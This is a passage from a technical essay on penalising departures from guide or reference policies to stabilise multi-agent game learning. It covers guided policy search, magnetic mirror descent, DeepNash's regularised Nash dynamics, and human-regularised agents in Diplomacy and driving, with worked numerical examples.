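*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search*, by Li and colleagues (a different group from the designers of MAGPO), applies such a penalty to the linear control games in which Mazumdar and colleagues found cycling policy gradients. Agent i pushes on the shared system by uᵢ = −Kᵢx, where x is the system's state, so its policy is the matrix Kᵢ. In its original cost Jᵢ, the matrix Rᵢ sets the price of effort. The penalised cost is

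Ĵᵢ = Jᵢ + ρ E[ Σₜ (uᵢ − ǔᵢ)ᵀ Rᵢ (uᵢ − ǔᵢ) ]

Here ǔᵢ = −Ǩᵢx is the guide's push in the same state. The guide can be any set of policies that brings the system to rest, even one far from an equilibrium.

Their Proposition 1 has three parts:

- Near an equilibrium of the original game, the gradients change smoothly with the policies, so there is a limit to how unstable learning can be there.
- For a large enough ρ, the penalised game has an equilibrium that attracts policy-gradient learners that start close to it, provided their steps are small enough. They approach it exponentially fast.
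- The penalised equilibrium K̂ᵢ lies within a certain distance of a weighted average of the guide Ǩᵢ and the original equilibrium Kᵢ\*.

The bound on that distance is

‖K̂ᵢ − [ρǨᵢ + Kᵢ\*]/(1 + ρ)‖ ≤ ‖Rᵢ⁻¹‖ ‖Bᵢᵀ‖ ‖P̂ᵢÂ − PᵢA\*‖ / (1 + ρ)

The matrix Bᵢ describes how agent i's actions affect the system's state. Pᵢ gives the agent's future cost from each state, and A\* describes how the state changes when every agent plays its equilibrium policy. P̂ᵢ and Â are the corresponding quantities in the penalised game.

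The formula follows from two conditions. At the original equilibrium, Kᵢ\* equals a response term, Mᵢ = Rᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢA\*. At the penalised equilibrium, (1 + ρ)K̂ᵢ equals ρǨᵢ plus the new response term M̂ᵢ. Subtracting the first condition from the second shows that K̂ᵢ differs from the weighted average of Kᵢ\* and Ǩᵢ by (M̂ᵢ − Mᵢ)/(1 + ρ).

Suppose an agent's policy is a single number, equal to 0.5 at the equilibrium and 0.8 under the guide. At ρ = 0.1, the weighted average of the two is 0.527. If the penalty also changes the other agents' behaviour, raising the response term from 0.5 to 0.55, the agent ends at 0.573. The error term accounts for this indirect effect, which is the same kind that moved y away from 0 in the earlier game.

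A designer cannot evaluate the error term in advance, because it depends on the penalised equilibrium. The inequality is also least informative when ρ is small, because dividing the error term by 1 + ρ then hardly reduces it. It holds for every equilibrium of the original game. If the game has two, a weakly penalised result cannot be close to both, so the error term must be large for at least one.

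### What the proof leaves to experiment

Li and colleagues prove stability by letting ρ grow without limit. The penalised equilibrium then approaches the guide, where the penalty is certain to damp every deviation. For a large enough ρ, this damping outweighs any instability in the original game. The proof does not establish how large ρ must be, so it guarantees stability only where the agents may end up close to the guide and the bias can be greatest.

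The argument does not carry over to small ρ because the penalty is more complicated here than in the game with x and y. An agent can reduce its penalty by following the guide more closely or by steering the system towards states where its disagreement with the guide is penalised less. The other agents also influence which states the system reaches, so away from the guide the penalty may fail to damp some combinations of policy changes.

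The evidence for small penalty weights is numerical. In a two-agent game, gradient learners cycled without a penalty. When they were penalised for departing from a deliberately biased guide, with a weight ρ of only 0.001, they converged close to the true equilibrium. Larger weights moved them further from it. Li and colleagues conclude that the best weight is the smallest one that stabilises learning.

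Effort reduces an agent's reward at a rate of 0.01 in this game, so the successful penalty subtracted only 0.00001 per squared unit of departure. Such a small penalty probably stabilised learning only because the game was already close to stable. Other games may need a much larger one.

### Cars and basketball players

For nonlinear systems, Li and colleagues recompute the guide during training. From a sampled state, the program simulates the current policies for 10 or 20 steps and builds a linear approximation of the game around that path. It then solves the approximate game and recommends the solution's first move. If the approximate game has several equilibria, every agent gets its recommendation from the same one, so the guide also helps select an equilibrium. The designer can lower ρ from time to time.

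Unlike a fixed guide, this one adds no penalty when the current policies already solve the approximate game, because the recommended correction is zero. The remaining bias then depends on how well the short, linear game represents the real one. Proposition 1 does not cover this version.

In one test, a lead car had to bring two others into a target lane. The followers' costs depended on their sideways distance from the leader, and the leader's cost depended on the followers' distance from the target lane. The other test was a basketball formation with three attackers and three defenders. The attacking centre and guard had to stand at set distances from the basket, the forward had to screen the guard's defender, and each defender had to stay between an opponent and the basket.

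Li and colleagues compared their method with three established algorithms. They also compared it with a version of one of those algorithms that penalised all effort, which amounts to penalising any departure from a guide that recommends doing nothing. They trained each method with five random seeds and plotted total reward against computing time, including the time spent computing the guide.

| Test | Guided method | Other methods |
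|---|---|---|
| Three cars | Highest reward and lowest variance | With independent learners, one follower got stuck within the same computing time |
| Six basketball players | Good policies soonest, with low variance, especially early in training | The do-nothing guide reduced variance but slowed learning |

The trained networks also chose moves in about 0.0016 seconds, while a conventional solver for such games took 0.05 seconds for the cars and 0.64 seconds for the basketball players.

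These tests support the claim that guidance speeds up learning, but they provide little evidence about bias. Total reward does not show whether an individual agent could gain by switching policies, and Li and colleagues did not measure that gain because exact equilibria are hard to compute in these games. The guided method also uses a model of how the system moves, so part of its advantage may come from the model rather than the penalty.

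### Shrinking the penalty

Reducing ρ during training can remove the bias. In the game with x and y, a weight of 1/(1 + t) brings the agents to (0, 0), and their distance from it falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. A weight of e^(−t) falls too quickly. Its total over all time is 1, so two runs that start a distance of 1 apart are still 0.37 apart at the end, and at most one can have reached the equilibrium. The weight must fall slowly enough for its total to grow without limit.

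The step size has to fall as well. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this for magnetic mirror descent, which penalises both departures from a reference policy, the "magnet", and large changes between steps. The theorem covers monotone games, in which exact gradient learning in very small steps never moves two joint policies further apart. These include two-player zero-sum games with a single state, but not the coordination table, because agents that start on opposite sides of the one-third threshold end at different equilibria.

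With a fixed magnet, the agents converge to the penalised equilibrium if the step size is at most ρ/L², where L measures how sharply the gradients respond to a change in the policies. At the largest step allowed, the theorem guarantees that the squared distance to that equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ρ²/L² per step. With L = 1, as in the game with x and y, the guaranteed reduction is about 1 per cent per step at ρ = 0.1 and 0.01 per cent at ρ = 0.01. Reducing the penalty weight ρ tenfold thus makes the guaranteed progress about a hundred times slower.

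Sokota and colleagues tested a shrinking penalty without proving that it converges. In small poker and board games, it competed well with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker, although an improved version of that method did best. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) describes other algorithms whose current policies provably converge. These reduce the penalty's weight on a suitable schedule or according to how close the agents are to an equilibrium. The paper adds that they are often slow because it is hard to choose a learning rate to match the shrinking weight.

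In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) found that a penalty can also become too weak. In a simplified form of poker, they lowered its weight from 1 to various final values, and learning could diverge when the final value was low. With the best final value, 0.05, players could still gain a total of 0.10 by switching strategies, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method.

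### Moving the reference

The designer can instead keep ρ constant and update the reference policies. The agents train until their policies converge, those policies become the new reference, and the agents train again. If the reference is an equilibrium of the original game, each agent's reference policy is already a best response to the others, so the penalty no longer pulls the agents away from it.

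In the game with x and y, if both references move to the last resting point, each round multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by ρ/√(1 + ρ²).

| Rounds completed | Distance at ρ = 0.1 | Distance at ρ = 1 | Distance at ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original guides) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.354 | 0.985 |

A weak penalty brings agents closer to the equilibrium in each round, but each round takes longer. In the time agents at ρ = 0.1 need to cover 99 per cent of the way to their first resting point, agents at ρ = 1 can complete ten such rounds and come within about 0.03 of the equilibrium. A strong penalty can therefore be useful when the reference moves, even though it would cause a large bias if the reference stayed fixed.

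DeepMind used this method, called regularised Nash dynamics, in DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop of three steps:

1. The program changes the rewards. Each player loses ρ times the logarithm of the ratio between its own probability of the action it took and the reference's probability of that action. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.
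2. The players learn under the changed rewards until they are close to a resting point.
3. That resting point becomes the new reference.

They illustrate the loop with matching pennies, using ρ = 0.2 and a reference policy under which both players show heads 99.9 per cent of the time. The first row of results below is theirs, and the next two continue the calculation.

| Round | Agent 1 shows heads | Agent 2 shows heads |
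|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

The agents are close to the true equilibrium of 50 per cent after three rounds, despite a very poor starting reference.

Perolat and colleagues (2020) proved that, with a fixed reference, idealised learners in a monotone game approach the penalised equilibrium exponentially fast. They also proved that, with a moving reference, the successive penalised equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game if the agents solve each penalised game exactly and every equilibrium of the original game gives all actions a positive probability. They conjecture that the last condition is unnecessary. Stratego almost certainly violates it, because some moves are plainly bad.

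DeepNash learned without human games or search. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon games platform, which put it third in the all-time rankings, and more than 97 per cent of games against existing Stratego programs. These results show that the method works at a large scale, but they do not measure how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium. The program also filtered out unlikely actions and obvious mistakes after training, so the moving penalty does not account for all of its strength.

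Abe and colleagues (2023) prove a rate of convergence without requiring every action to have a positive probability. Their theorem covers monotone games with smooth payoffs and measures departures from the reference policy by squared distance. The step size must be below 2ρ/(3ρ² + 8L²), and the interval between updates of the reference policy must grow with the logarithm of the planned number of steps, T. With exact gradients, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. With noisy gradients, the guaranteed rate is only about 1/T^(1/10), so halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many steps.

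*NashDreamer* (2026), which compares DeepNash's algorithm with magnetic mirror descent, mentions no known convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet moves or the penalty shrinks. The theorem from 2023 appears to supply one for a moving magnet and squared distances. Sokota and colleagues show that magnetic mirror descent is equivalent to ordinary mirror descent on the penalised objective with a different step size, the update that Abe and colleagues analyse. The theorem does not apply to the version most common in reinforcement learning, because that version measures distance between action probabilities differently.

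If the reference policy were reset to the current policy after every step, the penalty would always start from zero and would not damp the cycle. If the reference stays fixed too long, a neural network may change a great deal between updates, and the penalty then pulls it back towards outdated behaviour. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared periodic updates with a running average of past policies. At settings with the same average delay, policies collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with updates every 200 steps and in none of 40 with the running average. Across the full range of settings, however, the two methods did not differ significantly, and more frequent periodic updates also prevented the collapse.

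### Penalising only one player

In a two-player zero-sum game, removing one of the two penalties can remove the bias from one player's policy. If only the first agent in the game with x and y has a penalty, the second agent stops adjusting y only when x = 0. Learning then converges to x = 0 and y = ρ, so the first agent plays its exact equilibrium policy even though its guide is wrong. However, for ρ below 2, learning converges at the rate ρ/2, compared with ρ when both agents have penalties.

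The second agent can fully counter the guide's pull only up to a threshold, which is ρ = 1 in this game. If x and y must both lie between −1 and 1 and ρ is 2, the second agent cannot raise y above 1, so x ends at 0.5.

Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* that such a threshold exists for a penalty that pulls one player's strategy towards zero, in every two-player zero-sum game whose payoff is linear in each player's strategy. If the penalty is below the threshold and the step size is small enough, the penalised player's strategy converges exponentially fast to an exact equilibrium strategy. Solving the game again with the penalty on the other player gives that player's equilibrium strategy.

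The test used a biased version of rock-paper-scissors with a weight of 1.5. With one penalty, the player reached its equilibrium strategy. With two penalties, it settled far from that strategy, and with none it kept cycling. The threshold was about 2.5 in this game, but it depends on the payoffs, so the paper also gives a variant that does not require the designer to know the threshold.

### When the pull is wanted

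Sometimes the designer wants agents to stay near the guide because the agents will play with people. Suppose the people in the coordination game with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 always play B. Agents that train only with copies of themselves may settle on A and earn 4 each, but they earn 0 with a human partner. A guide that imitates people leads them to B, which earns them 2 with either a copy or a person.

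Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need allies, poses this problem on a larger scale. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) covers the version without negotiation and describes an earlier program, DORA, that learned without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the full game with agents other than itself.

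The remedy builds on piKL, a method by Jacob and colleagues. It searches for good moves with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human players. The penalty is ρ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For given estimates Q(a) of what each move is worth, the best policy under the penalty chooses move a with a probability proportional to

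guide(a) × e^(Q(a)/ρ)

Suppose people choose among three moves as in the second column below.

| Move's estimated value | Human players | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 58% | 0.3% |
| 0.55 | 29% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 1% | 2% | 83% |

At ρ = 0.1, the agent plays somewhat better than people but still much like them. At ρ = 0.01, it mostly chooses a move that people rarely make. Jacob and colleagues found that their penalised search predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much more strongly. Some of the bias towards the guide evidently made the model of human play more accurate, because people also choose better moves more often.

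*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* added reinforcement learning to this method and entered two versions of its agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both versions scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. The agents also relied on search and learned value estimates, so the ranking does not measure the effect of the penalty alone.

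*DipLLM* (2025) uses the same kind of search to produce training data. It fine-tunes a language model with 8 billion parameters to play Diplomacy, using data built from the values the search gives to possible moves. The human guide thus affects the final agent through its training data.

Recent work on simulated driving has the same aim. Cars that learn only from rewards for reaching goals and avoiding collisions may accelerate or turn in ways that human drivers would not. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a divergence penalty and a reward for actions that have high probability under a model of human driving. That model uses information about the whole traffic situation, while each learning car observes only its own surroundings. A car may therefore be unable to match a recommendation that depends on something it cannot observe, as can also happen when agents imitate the central guide in MAGPO.

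*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play with and without a penalty for departing from human driving. Both groups learned comparably effective driving strategies. The penalised cars stayed close to human behaviour, while the others moved steadily further from it as training continued. A fixed penalty can exclude good policies that are far from the guide, so the paper's conclusion that the penalty does not restrict which outcomes the cars can achieve is too strong as a general claim. In this task, though, many ways of driving seem to work about equally well, so the penalty could keep the cars close to human driving with little loss of performance.
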